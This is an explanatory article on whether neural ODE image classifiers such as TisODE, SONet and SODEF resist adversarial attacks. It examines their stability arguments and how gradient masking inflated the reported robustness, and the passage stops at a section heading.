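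To test this, they build composite networks by joining early layers saved at one stage of training to later layers saved at another. In the main version of the test, an image's consistency is the share of composites, over a range of stages, that give it the same label as the complete later-stage network. In a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, later layers saved after 300 passes through the data classified over 98% of the training images correctly when joined to early layers saved at any point after 150 passes. The early and later layers matched less well as the gap between their stages grew.

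For most test images, consistency was close to 1, even after heavy blur, noise or other corruption. When Ruan and colleagues gave 40% of the training images random labels, this pattern disappeared, and many predictions depended on when the early layers had been saved. They conclude that high consistency requires labels that match the images. However, consistency measures only whether a composite agrees with the complete network, and both can give the same wrong label.

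Ruan and colleagues also measured accuracy directly. They kept the early layers of the trained network fixed, reset the later ones to random values and retrained those. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.0% to 91.2% when they kept only the first group of layers, and to 91.5% when they kept the first two. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test images with 15 types of corruption at five strengths, the average error rose from 31.6% to 32.6% and 32.9% respectively. Accuracy on the corrupted images therefore fell by 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points. The paper reports a 3–4% drop in accuracy, which is actually the relative rise in error. Without repeated runs, it is hard to rule out chance as the cause of these differences.

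Ruan and colleagues tested generalisation and resistance to corruption, but they ran no adversarial attacks. The blur and noise in CIFAR-10-C are not designed to fool the network under test.

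## Neural ODE classifiers and the effect of the solver

A neural ODE block is closer to the dynamical picture than a residual network with h = 1. It takes the incoming features as the state at time 0, uses a numerical solver to follow the learned equation dy/dt = f(y, t) up to a fixed time, usually 1, and outputs the state at that time. In 2019, two research groups reported that image classifiers built around such a block resist attacks better than ordinary ones, even without training on adversarial examples. Later experiments showed that some solvers make a network look robust when it isn't.

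### The claims of 2019

Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, compared pairs of small classifiers. Both classifiers in a pair used convolutional layers to extract features from the image and a final linear layer to compute the scores. Between these layers, one classifier had a neural ODE and the other had a residual block, with about the same number of parameters. Yan and colleagues solved the ODE with ten Euler steps of size 0.1. They tested each classifier only on images it had classified correctly before the perturbation.

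Yan and colleagues' attacks included projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes the image in small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, and brings the image back within the perturbation limit whenever a step exceeds it. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on clean and noisy images. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers, ImageNet is a large photograph collection from which they used ten classes, and TisODE is their more elaborate neural ODE.

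| Images and PGD limit per pixel | Residual block | Neural ODE | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 32.9% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0% | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| SVHN, 5/255 | 14.0% | 27.2% | 28.2% |
| ImageNet subset, 5/255 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |

The neural ODE outperformed the residual block in every row of the table, though on the ImageNet subset its lead was about as large as the variation between training runs. It was also more accurate under random noise. When both models were trained without noisy images, the neural ODE classified 73.2% of MNIST digits correctly under the heaviest noise, compared with 56.4% for the residual block.

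The comparison is flawed because the solver applies f ten times, while the residual block acts only once. Yan and colleagues corrected for this in an extra MNIST experiment. The residual network applied the same block 20 times and the neural ODE took 20 Euler steps, so the two networks differed mainly in the factor of 0.05 that scales each Euler step. Under the one-step gradient attack with a limit of 0.15, the neural ODE led by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 20.1 in the original experiment. At 0.3, it led by 3.7 points instead of 18.1. Most of the original lead therefore seems to come from applying one block many times, not from following a differential equation closely. Under PGD with a limit of 0.2, both networks did badly: the neural ODE scored 11.8% and the residual network 4.8%. Both had trained only on clean images, which suggests that noisy training images contributed much of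 the 64.7% in the table.

Also in 2019, Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues compared an eight-block residual network with a classifier that did nearly all its processing in a single neural ODE (*On the Robustness to Adversarial Examples of Neural ODE Image Classifiers*). They used the Dormand–Prince solver (Dopri5), which chooses its step sizes to keep each step's estimated error below a set tolerance. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.1, ten steps of PGD fooled the residual network on 32% of the MNIST digits and the neural ODE, with a tolerance of 0.0001, on 12%.

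On CIFAR-10 the difference was small. At a limit of 0.01, the attack succeeded on 81% of the images for the residual network and 73% for the neural ODE. At 0.03, close to the 8/255 limit common in CIFAR-10 studies, it succeeded on every image for both networks. A third network, with two residual blocks in front of the neural ODE, was hardly more robust than the purely residual one.

Carrara and colleagues also found that a less accurate solver made the attack fail more often. They trained each network with a solver tolerance of 0.001, then changed the tolerance but not the weights. On CIFAR-10, at the limit of 0.01, raising the tolerance from 0.0001 to 1 reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 28%, while the error on clean images rose only from 9.1% to 11.3%. If the stability of the learned equation protected the network, solving that equation more accurately should not have made the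 network easier to fool.

### Trajectories that never cross can still separate

Yan and colleagues attribute their results to the fact that two solutions of the same differential equation never meet, provided that f has a finite Lipschitz constant. If the feature is a single number, a slightly perturbed feature starts between two neighbours of the original and must stay between their trajectories. The final distance between those neighbours therefore limits how far the perturbation can move the output.

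But this argument doesn't limit the final distance between the neighbours. The trajectories of dy/dt = 3y never cross, yet by time 1 the distance between any two of them has grown by a factor of e³, or about 20. With more than one feature, even the first step of the argument fails, because a trajectory can go around its neighbours instead of staying between them.

If C is the Lipschitz constant of f with respect to the features, the distance grows by at most a factor of e^(CT) over a time T. In the example, C is 3 and the distance grows by exactly this factor. Yan and colleagues cite this inequality but consider C too difficult to bound directly, so they designed TisODE (time-invariant steady neural ODE) as an alternative.

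TisODE uses an f that depends only on the features, not on time. Suppose a perturbed input starts at a point that the original trajectory reaches a short time s later. The perturbed input then follows the same path, ahead of the original by s. When the solver stops at time T, the two outputs differ by the distance the original would cover between T and T + s. This distance is small if the original has almost stopped moving by T. Yan and colleagues therefore run the solver to 2T during training and penalise any movement after T, summed over the training images.

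The reasoning covers only perturbations along the image's own trajectory, which is just one direction in the feature space, and an attacker can choose any other. A rest point can also be unstable. In the equation dy/dt = 3y, an image whose features start at y = 0 stays there, so its penalty is zero, but an input that starts 0.01 away is about 0.2 away at t = 1.

In the table, the penalty improves accuracy under PGD by 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points. The gain was much larger in one experiment where Yan and colleagues also trained on adversarial digits from the one-step attack. Under PGD with a limit of 0.3, TisODE had 78.9% accuracy, compared with 12.3% for the plain neural ODE and 5.3% for the residual network. However, Huang, Yu and colleagues describe TisODE as weak under PGD in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*.

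### Smaller steps and implicit steps

Other researchers looked for the cause of vulnerability in how a residual network discretises its differential equation. *Interpolation between Residual and Non-Residual Networks* (2020) lists smaller Euler steps and implicit schemes among the proposals for improving robustness.

Chu, Wei and Zhao (2020), in *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, blame the step size. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of f. One residual layer with step size h then increases the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of 1 + hK, so n layers increase it by at most

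(1 + hK)ⁿ ≤ e^(nhK).

Chu and colleagues conclude that a perturbation stays under control when h is very small, and that the usual h = 1 "destroys the upper bound", but their derivation holds for every positive h, including 1. For a fixed total time, smaller steps make the first expression larger. With K = 1 and a total time of 10, it limits growth to a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for ten layers with h = 1, and to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for infinitely small steps. Actual growth can be below these limits. For some equations, such as a rotation, smaller steps do reduce it, but the inequality gives no reason to expect this in general.

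Their own experiment also went against the explanation. They trained eleven 56-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, with step sizes h from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰, and found no obvious robustness at any of them. The networks with the smallest steps were hard to train and did badly even on clean images. The test was crude, because the adversarial images came from a one-step attack on a different network and the limits on the perturbation, from 0.1 to 0.5 per pixel, were very large. Still, a smaller h might not help, because training can make f ten times larger when h is ten times smaller, which leaves the layer unchanged.

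Chu and colleagues concluded from this result that residual networks cannot be naturally robust and that neural ODEs are needed. The result is equally consistent with the view that step size was never the main problem.

An implicit scheme changes the layer more fundamentally. Li, He and Lin (2020), in *Implicit Euler Skip Connections*, replace the usual update with

y(i+1) = y(i) + h f(y(i+1)).

The correction now depends on the layer's output instead of its input, so the network must solve an equation at every layer. For f(y) = λy, the ordinary Euler step multiplies a perturbation by 1 + hλ and the implicit step multiplies it by 1/(1 − hλ). With λ = −2.1 and h = 1, these factors are −1.1 and about 0.32. Ten ordinary layers therefore multiply the size of the perturbation by about 2.6, while ten implicit layers reduce it to about a hundred-thousandth of its original size.

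Implicit steps can stabilise a network even when its equation is unstable. With λ = 3 and h = 1, each implicit step halves a perturbation, although the exact solution enlarges it 20-fold over the same time. With λ = 0.5 and the same step size, however, each step doubles the perturbation. A discretised network can thus be either more or less stable than its equation.

Li and colleagues prove that implicit layers are stable at least as often as ordinary ones. If h = 1 and J is the Jacobian of f, an ordinary layer enlarges no small perturbation when I + J lengthens no vector, and an implicit layer enlarges none when I − J shortens no vector. The first condition implies the second, because (I − J)v = 2v − (I + J)v, and subtracting a vector no longer than v from 2v leaves a vector at least as long as v. To compare whole networks, the proof assumes that the Jacobians have the same probability distribution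 in both kinds of network after training, which is hard to justify. It also assumes that each implicit layer solves its equation exactly, but the actual networks start from the ordinary layer's output and take only a few small gradient steps towards the solution.

Without adversarial training, the gains were small. Under the one-step attack with a limit of 0.15 on MNIST, accuracy rose from 88.45% to 92.27% with three gradient steps per layer. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1/255, accuracy rose from 67.89% to 68.69%. Accuracy on clean images rose by almost as much, from 91.65% to 92.22%. Li and colleagues also trained networks on adversarial images, but the robustness of those networks can't show that stable propagation alone is enough.

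### SONet and its stability theorem

A much larger effect appeared in SONet, the stabilised neural ODE network that Huang and colleagues designed. Each of its blocks splits the features into two parts, x and z, which change at the rates

dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx),  dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz),

where W is a weight matrix, σ an activation function and γ a small damping factor. The combined weight matrix, apart from the damping, is antisymmetric, as in Haber and Ruthotto's design. The output of the block is the final value of z.

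Huang and colleagues state a theorem that this block is stable if γ is positive and the slope of σ is positive everywhere. Stable here means that for every distance δ there is a distance ε such that two inputs less than ε apart have outputs less than δ apart, however long the solver runs.

The theorem does not specify the size of ε. A block that made every perturbation a million times larger would satisfy it with ε = δ/1,000,000. For a fixed running time, the inequality with e^(CT) already guarantees such an ε for any neural ODE whose f has a finite Lipschitz constant. The theorem adds that ε need not shrink as the running time grows, which matters little for a network that always runs for the same time.

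The proof also has a gap. It correctly shows that all eigenvalues of the Jacobian have a negative real part, but this does not imply its conclusion that the combined length of x and z can never increase. One counterexample is a block with one x, one z, W = 1, tanh as σ and negligible damping, started at x = z = 3. (SONet's feature blocks also start with z equal to x.) In this block, log cosh x + log cosh z stays constant along the trajectory, so when x has fallen to 0, z has risen to about 5.3, and the combined length has grown from 4.2 to 5.3.

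Even a correct limit on length would not be enough, because two feature vectors can move apart while both keep their length. In this small block, the features circle the origin, and larger loops take longer than smaller ones. Without damping, two inputs on neighbouring loops drift out of step and eventually reach opposite sides of the origin. No radius ε can prevent that, so the theorem fails for this block when γ is exactly zero. Huang and colleagues set γ to zero in their experiments.

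### From 62% to near zero

SONet's results were nevertheless striking. Huang and colleagues replaced the layers of a ten-layer residual network with their blocks, trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images and solved the equations with Dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.1. They also tested SOBlock, in which only the first layer was a stabilised block. For comparison, they trained the ordinary ten-layer network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for an image and its perturbed copy. The table gives accuracies for the wider versions of these networks. All the attacks had a nominal limit of 0.031 per pixel.

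| Attack | SONet | SOBlock | Ordinary network with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.36% | 91.57% | 76.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 61.62% | 62.35% | 45.24% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 24.25% | 55.43% | 44.70% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 11.20% | 0% | 39.77% |
| SPSA | 15.10% | 11.68% | 65.97% |

When Huang and colleagues extended a PGD attack from 20 steps to 1,000, SONet's accuracy fell from 61.62% to 24.25%, while the TRADES network's fell by only half a percentage point. SONet had seemed more robust than adversarially trained networks under the 20-step attack, and more accurate on clean images, but that attack had evidently stopped long before it found the worst perturbations of SONet.

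SOBlock's results are also hard to explain with stable propagation. It resisted PGD better than SONet did, although all its layers after the first were ordinary layers that could amplify a perturbation.

The Carlini–Wagner attack also follows gradients, but it is designed to reduce the margin between the correct class's score and the highest other score instead of increasing the training loss. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) uses no gradients from the network. It makes small random changes to the image and uses the resulting scores to estimate which direction reduces the margin. Both attacks left SONet and SOBlock with little accuracy, and the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the narrower versions of both to 0% accuracy.

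SPSA was weaker than PGD against the TRADES network, leaving 66% of the images correctly classified compared with 45% for PGD. Against SOBlock, SPSA was stronger, leaving 12% correctly classified compared with 55% for the longest PGD attack. When an attack that estimates the gradient does better than one that computes it, the computed gradient is probably misleading, which is called gradient masking. The defence makes the attack search in poor directions but doesn't remove the harmful perturbations, so an attack that searches differently can still find them.

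To find the source of the masking, Huang and colleagues put one stabilised block at the front of a larger residual network and trained separate copies with different solvers. They repeated the test with an ordinary neural ODE without the antisymmetric weights.

| Block | Solver | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised | Euler, fixed step | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
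| Stabilised | Runge–Kutta, fixed step | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |
| Stabilised | Dopri5, adaptive steps | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| Ordinary | Euler, fixed step | 87.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Runge–Kutta, fixed step | 87.78% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Dopri5, adaptive steps | 87.41% | 42.69% | 13.14% |

Every network with fixed steps lost all its accuracy, with or without the antisymmetric weights, while both networks with adaptive steps kept some. Two other adaptive solvers gave results similar to those of Dopri5 for the stabilised block. The stabilised design was more accurate than the ordinary one when both used Dopri5, but the apparent robustness of both designs depended on using an adaptive solver.

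### How adaptive steps mislead an attack

At each step, Dopri5 computes two estimates of the next state, one more accurate than the other, and treats the difference between them as the error. If the error is within the tolerance, the solver accepts the step. Otherwise it tries again with a shorter one. It also uses the error to set the length of the next step, which is longer when the error is smaller.

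As a result, the solver's steps depend on the image, so an attack that changes the pixels also changes the times at which the solver evaluates f. Huang and colleagues recorded this for an ordinary neural ODE. At a tolerance of 0.1, the solver reached time 1 in two steps, and the end of the first step moved from 0.262 to 0.244 over 1,000 iterations of PGD. At a tolerance of 0.001, the attack moved the endpoints of the steps less, but by the end the solver was taking four steps instead of three, and a change in the number of steps can make the output jump.

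Small numerical errors of this kind hardly affect the output but can dominate its gradient. For example, if a score should equal x but the solver computes x + 0.001 sin(10,000x), the error never exceeds 0.001, yet the slope varies between −9 and 11 when it should be 1. An attack that follows this slope will often move in the wrong direction, while one that compares the scores at x and x + 0.1 is barely affected by the error. A real solver's errors are less regular, but the example shows why SPSA can succeed where PGD fails. PGD is especially sensitive because it uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so when the true entry is close to zero, a tiny error can reverse the change to a pixel.

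If larger errors mask the gradient more, a looser tolerance should make PGD less successful. Huang and colleagues saw this with Dopri5, where the stabilised block's accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD was 63.20% at a tolerance of 0.1 and 46.20% at 0.001. Accuracy also fell steadily with the adaptive Heun solver, from 55.84% to 45.33%, but showed no steady trend with Bosh3, the third adaptive solver.

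The success of the Carlini–Wagner attack complicates this explanation. The attack also computes gradients through the solver, so those gradients must still contain useful information. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss that PGD uses. When a network is very confident, this loss is almost flat around the image, so small numerical errors can outweigh its gradient. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses the gap between two scores, which does not flatten in the same way. The masking may therefore come from the combination of adaptive steps and PGD's loss, and the experiments do not separate the two.

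Masking is also a simple explanation for the effect of tolerance that Carrara and colleagues observed. They suggested that a less precise solver blurs the decision boundary and weakens the perturbation as it passes through the network. In support, they found that the features of clean and attacked images were closer together at looser tolerances. But they computed each attack at the same tolerance they used to compare the features, so the features would also have been closer if the looser solver had led the attack in worse directions. They attacked only with PGD, so their results cannot distinguish real damping from masking.

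Chu and colleagues reported even higher accuracy with Dopri5. After 40 steps of PGD on MNIST, their neural ODE still classified 93.62% of the digits correctly at a limit of 0.2 and 75.23% at a limit of 0.5. Under the one-step attack at 0.5, it classified 97.48% correctly. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every digit into the same grey square. A classifier must give all these squares the same label, so its accuracy under the worst perturbation can't be much above 10%, and the attacks at this limit failed to find perturbations that would have caused more errors.

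On CIFAR-10, the same kind of network kept 59.06% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 41.61% to 44.72% for three adversarially trained networks. Its accuracy on clean images was only 69.94%. When Chu and colleagues switched to Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted labels and no gradients, the neural ODE also failed, though less badly than a residual network at the larger perturbations. On MNIST, Boundary Attack had almost no effect, but they allowed it only 1,000 queries. They ran the MNIST equation to time 100 and the CIFAR-10 equation to time 500. Even if K were as small as 0.1, the theoretical limit on growth for MNIST would be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is too large to guarantee robustness.

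### What a fixed step can test

The 0% results are not enough to conclude that a stable differential equation does not protect a network. The fixed-step solvers in that experiment took a single step of h = 1, since the equation runs to time 1. With Euler's method, this made the stabilised block an ordinary layer with antisymmetric weights. An Euler step always expands a rotation, so the block's failure is weak evidence about the exact solution.

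The Runge–Kutta result is harder to dismiss because the method, which combines four evaluations of f in each step, follows a slow rotation very closely. For a linear rotation at speed ω, one step with h = 1 does not increase distances if ω is below about 2.8, but at ω = 5 it multiplies them by about 21. One can't tell whether the discretised block was stable without knowing how fast the features rotated in the trained network.

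A perfectly stable block also could not have protected the rest of the network, because in the solver comparison only the first block had antisymmetric weights, and dozens of ordinary layers followed it. The experiment does refute the claim that stabilising this block made the network resist PGD, but it leaves open whether a network with stable propagation from the pixels to the scores would be robust. The Carlini–Wagner and SPSA attacks on the full SONet come closer to testing that, because they fooled the network as it actually ran. But γ was zero, the theorem did not apply, and Huang and colleagues did not measure how much the trained blocks amplified perturbations.

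A more direct test would keep the weights of a trained network and solve its equation with many small fixed steps. The result would stay close to the exact solution, and the attacker could compute accurate gradients. If PGD then succeeded, it would show that gradient masking had made the network look robust. If PGD and other attacks failed, the robustness could be attributed to the equation itself.

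Yan and colleagues used fixed steps, so adaptive steps cannot explain their results. Their neural ODEs may really have been more robust than the residual networks they were compared with. But the plain neural ODE was still vulnerable, with at most 27.2% accuracy on SVHN and the ImageNet subset under PGD at 5/255.

Jaroudi, Malý and colleagues (2022), in *Standalone Neural ODEs with Sensitivity Analysis*, cite the findings of both 2019 groups as established, but their own experiment shows that training matters too. Their network was a single equation, with no other layers before or after it, solved with 150 Euler steps. They trained it once with a standard form of gradient descent and once with a conjugate gradient method, which chooses its search directions and step lengths differently. On MNIST digits reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, attacks of 15 steps succeeded less often against the networks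 trained with conjugate gradients. Since the solver and the form of the equation were the same, the difference must come from the weights that training found. However, the attacks were short, and an attack that Jaroudi and colleagues designed outperformed PGD on most networks trained in the standard way but not on those trained with conjugate gradients, so part of the difference may again reflect how well each attack works on each network.

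## Defences that pull features towards stable equilibria

Haber and Ruthotto avoided strong decay because it erases the differences between classes. In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) tried to use decay without erasing those differences. Their design, SODEF, uses a differential equation that should pull the features of different classes towards different stable equilibrium points, so that small perturbations die out while the classes stay apart.

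An equilibrium of dy/dt = f(y) is a point where f is zero, so features that start there stay there. The equilibrium is Lyapunov-stable if features that start close enough to it remain close, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. Kang and colleagues use the term "Lyapunov-stable" but also require convergence.

The equation dy/dt = y − y³ has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. Every positive starting value moves towards 1 and every negative one towards −1, while 0 is unstable. Two inputs that start at 0.8 and 1.2 are only about 0.00002 apart at time 5. If one class has features near 1 and the other near −1, this convergence is the effect Kang and colleagues want.

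### The parts of SODEF

The feature extractor, an ordinary image network without its last layer, turns the image into a list of features. A neural ODE block then processes the features, running to time 5 in most experiments. A final linear layer turns the result into scores.

Close to most equilibria, a nonlinear equation behaves like the linear one given by its Jacobian J at that point. The equilibrium is therefore asymptotically stable if every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part. Computing the eigenvalues of a large matrix at every training step is expensive, so Kang and colleagues use a condition on the entries of J instead. In every row i, they want

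J_ii < 0 and |J_ii| > Σ |J_ij|,

where the sum runs over all the other entries in the row. A matrix with this second property is called diagonally dominant. Each eigenvalue lies in a disc around one of the diagonal entries, with a radius equal to the sum for that row, so under both conditions no disc reaches zero. The matrix with rows (−3, 1) and (2, −4) passes, for example, and its eigenvalues are −2 and −5.

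This condition is usefully stricter than the eigenvalue test. It rules out the earlier matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), which enlarges perturbations even though its eigenvalues are negative. In a linear equation that meets the condition, the largest entry of a perturbation can never grow, because its own decay outweighs the combined push from all the other entries.

Training adds three penalties to the classification loss. The first penalises the speed ‖f‖ at the extracted features, so that they start near an equilibrium. The second is the exponential of the sum of J's diagonal entries, and the third is the exponential of the total amount by which the off-diagonal entries outweigh them. Because these two penalties sum over all the rows and average over the images, some rows can violate the condition while others compensate. Kang and colleagues did check the eigenvalues at the extracted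 features after training. All had negative real parts in the SODEF block they plotted, while many had positive real parts in an unconstrained neural ODE.

If the equilibria of two classes lie close together, each can protect only a small neighbourhood. Kang and colleagues therefore fix the final layer before training. It holds one unit vector per class, and these vectors point as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96 degrees. Training then pushes the block's output for each image towards its class vector.

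### How much damping the constraints require

Kang and colleagues criticise TisODE, the neural ODE with a penalty on late movement, because setting f = 0 everywhere satisfies all its constraints. The block is then an identity map, so no feature moves and no trajectories cross, but every perturbation passes through at full size.

SODEF's condition on the diagonal rules out an exact identity map but allows a map very close to it. To prove that their constraints can be satisfied, Kang and colleagues use the equation dz/dt = −β(z − c) for the features of each class, where c is a point among those features and β is a small positive number. With β = 0.01, running this equation to time 5 removes only about 5% of a perturbation. The penalties hardly discourage such a weak pull. In a block with 640 features, as in one of the extractors they used, both exponentials would equal e^(−6.4), or about 0.002.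 The classification loss may favour stronger damping, but the stability constraints don't require it.

They also prove that the equation cannot make every possible feature a stable equilibrium. If the features fill a whole region and f is zero throughout it, the Jacobian is also zero there and the features do not move. At best, the features can lie near a limited number of equilibria.

An experiment in the paper's appendix separates the effect of the stable block from that of the fixed final layer. Its stable block follows dz/dt = −CCᵀz, where C is a learned matrix, so the block cannot increase the distance between two feature vectors. Every network uses a ResNet-18 as its extractor, and the attack is 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10.

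| Block | Final layer | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | Trained | 2.6% |
| None | Fixed, classes spread apart | 20.5% |
| Unconstrained linear equation | Fixed, classes spread apart | 18.8% |
| Stable linear equation | Trained | 5.6% |
| Stable linear equation | Fixed, classes spread apart | 29.2% |

The stable block adds 3 percentage points when the final layer is trained and about 9 when it is fixed. Fixing the final layer adds 18 points without any block and 24 with the stable one. Most of the improvement in this experiment therefore comes from fixing the final layer, which does not involve differential equations. When C is invertible, the stable block pulls all features towards the origin, so it does not have a separate equilibrium for each class.

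### Robustness that depends on the running time

The full SODEF, with a nonlinear equation and a more accurate extractor, did much better under PGD. On CIFAR-10, it classified 55.59% of images correctly, compared with 3.21% for a plain neural ODE and 3.80% for TisODE. But each of the attack's 20 steps was as large as the perturbation limit, so the attack could not make fine adjustments.

Kang and colleagues also used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks on fixed classifiers. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically. The third looks for the nearest misclassified image, and the fourth, Square, searches at random using only the network's scores. With perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.5, SODEF's accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the integration time of its differential equation.

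| Running time | PGD variant with the usual training loss | Square | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.59% | 80.30% | 3.34% |
| 6 | 12.59% | 80.62% | 4.52% |
| 8 | 92.41% | 80.86% | 80.16% |
| 10 | 92.67% | 85.55% | 82.81% |

Kang and colleagues expected this improvement because features need time to converge to an equilibrium. But between times 6 and 8, the gradient attack almost stopped working, while Square, which doesn't use gradients, worked about as well as before. From time 8 on, Square was the more successful attack, which is a sign of gradient masking. If the block had removed the perturbations, Square should have become less successful too, though it was weak enough throughout that a modest drop would be hard to detect.

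Convergence can itself mask the gradient. In the equation dy/dt = y − y³, a small change to a starting value of 0.8 shrinks by a factor of about 11,000 by time 5. The attacker's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so numerical errors can dominate it. But a larger change that makes the starting value negative still sends the feature to the equilibrium at −1 instead of the one at 1.

Adaptive solvers, which account for SONet's apparent robustness, are less likely to explain SODEF's. SODEF had about the same accuracy with three fixed-step solvers, though Kang and colleagues tested these only with the one-step attack. They did find another sign of masking. SODEF's accuracy was 55.59% under direct PGD but fell to 34% on PGD images computed on a ResNet-18 with no ODE block, and a transferred attack should not be more effective than a direct one. Direct attacks were more effective than transferred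 ones against the linear variant, so its 29.2% accuracy is probably less inflated by masking.

### The re-evaluation

The most carefully scrutinised claim was about adding SODEF to an already robust network. Kang and colleagues took a large network trained with TRADES, the form of adversarial training described earlier, and replaced its last layer with a SODEF block and the fixed final layer. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255 per pixel, the original network's accuracy was 53.69% and the modified network's was 57.76%. With changes limited to a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the accuracies were 59.42% and 67.75%.

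Square was the least successful of the four attacks against the original network at 8/255, but the most successful against the SODEF version. This again suggests that the block made the gradients less useful.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-evaluated SODEF and eight other defences that do extra computation for each input. SODEF's designers had attacked it directly and had also tested it on images that AutoAttack generated against the base network. Croce and colleagues found two weaknesses in this transfer test. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the base network already misclassifies it or if the attack fails. The base network's accuracy was 85.48% on clean images and 53.69% under attack, so about 68% of the "attacked" images were unchanged clean images. AutoAttack also stops strengthening its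 attack on an image once the base network misclassifies it, so a slightly different network may still classify the image correctly.

They instead ran a PGD variant for 100 steps on the base network with several losses. They kept the images that scored highest on each loss, whether or not these fooled the base network, and counted an attack as successful if any of them fooled SODEF. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images.

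| Perturbation limit | Base network, AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred PGD variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per pixel | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 (Euclidean) | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

The result was similar for a larger base network with a robust accuracy of 66.56%. Adding SODEF reportedly raised this to 71.28%, but transferred attacks reduced it to 65.02%, and combining them with AutoAttack reduced it to 64.20%.

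SODEF's reported gain of 4 to 8 points disappeared under attacks that made no use of the ODE block, and a direct attack designed for the block might lower the accuracy further. Croce and colleagues conclude that SODEF weakens its base network, but the differences are too small to be sure, since 1.7 points is only 17 images out of 1,000.

They did not retest the versions of SODEF that use ordinary extractors, including the one that reached 82.81% with a running time of 10. Those figures therefore still come from Kang and colleagues' own attacks, whose results showed the signs of masking described above.

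### Why a stable equilibrium can preserve an error

The set of starting points from which features converge to an equilibrium is its basin of attraction. In the equation dy/dt = y − y³, the basin of 1 contains all positive numbers and the basin of −1 all negative ones. Suppose the equilibrium at 1 represents the first class, and an image of that class has a feature of 0.1. By time 5 the feature has moved to about 0.998. If an attacker lowers the initial feature by 0.15, it starts at −0.05 and ends at about −0.991. The equation has pulled the feature towards the wrong class and amplified the perturbation 13-fold instead of correcting it.

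A classifier that used only the sign of the original feature would have made the same mistake. The ODE block makes the final features more distinct but leaves the boundary between the classes at zero. In a real network, the edges of the basins may differ from the base classifier's boundary, but if they lie close to it, the same images will be vulnerable with or without the block. This would explain why attacks computed on the base network worked so well on SODEF. Croce and colleagues did not measure where the attacked features ended up, so this explanation is an inference.

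Under Kang and colleagues' guarantee, an equilibrium attracts all features within some distance of it. They do not compute that distance, and they acknowledge that an exact bound on the perturbation is hard to obtain. The theory also starts at the block's input, and the extractor may already have amplified the perturbation by then. If the features of a clean image lie at distance r from the edge of their basin of attraction and the extractor has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of the image smaller than r/L cannot push the features out of the basin. A guarantee for images would need a long enough running time and the values of r and L, neither of which can be derived from the sign of the eigenvalues.

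The block seems to offer some protection against perturbations of the features. When Kang and colleagues used a one-step attack that changed each feature directly by at most 0.5, accuracy was zero without a block, 18.5% with a plain neural ODE and 59.9% with SODEF. However, an attacker who changes the pixels may be able to change the features by much more.

Giving each class its own equilibrium also prevents the block from being contractive everywhere. Two basins cannot overlap, so there must be a boundary between them, and features that start arbitrarily close together on opposite sides of it end up far apart. Every classifier needs such a boundary, and its robustness depends on how far the images are from it, which stability near the equilibria does not determine.

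### Correcting the features at every layer

SODEF acts once, at the end of the network. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2021) proposed correcting the features at every layer, before the perturbation grows. Croce and colleagues describe the method as adding an offset to the output of each layer of a trained network. For each image, gradient descent searches for offsets that bring the features closer to a compressed and reconstructed version of themselves. The compression preserves the main patterns in clean features, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the features have been disturbed.

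A perturbation that follows those patterns causes little reconstruction error, so the method is unlikely to remove it. As with the basins, pulling features back towards clean-looking ones helps only if those clean-looking features belong to the right class.

Chen and colleagues reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a limit of 2/255, and only 11% at 8/255. They computed the attack on the undefended network, arguing that an attack on the full defence was infeasible because it would have to steer the offsets towards zero and the gradients were too hard to calculate. Croce and colleagues reject both arguments, because the defence can fail with non-zero offsets and an attacker can approximate the gradients.

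No trained models were available, so Croce and colleagues trained their own 20-layer residual network. Under the original kind of attack, their reproduction had 34.5% accuracy at 2/255, compared with 0% without the defence. (Their summary table lists 34.5% as the reported figure, but it comes from this reproduction.) They then adapted the attack to the defence by letting the defence compute its offsets, treating these as constants, and following the gradient of the network's final pass. With this change, the same 20-step PGD attack reduced accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger version reduced it to 5.6%. The reproduction was less robust than the original even before this change, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the defence lost most of its apparent robustness under the adapted attack, and it made each prediction 59 times slower.

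### Successors to SODEF

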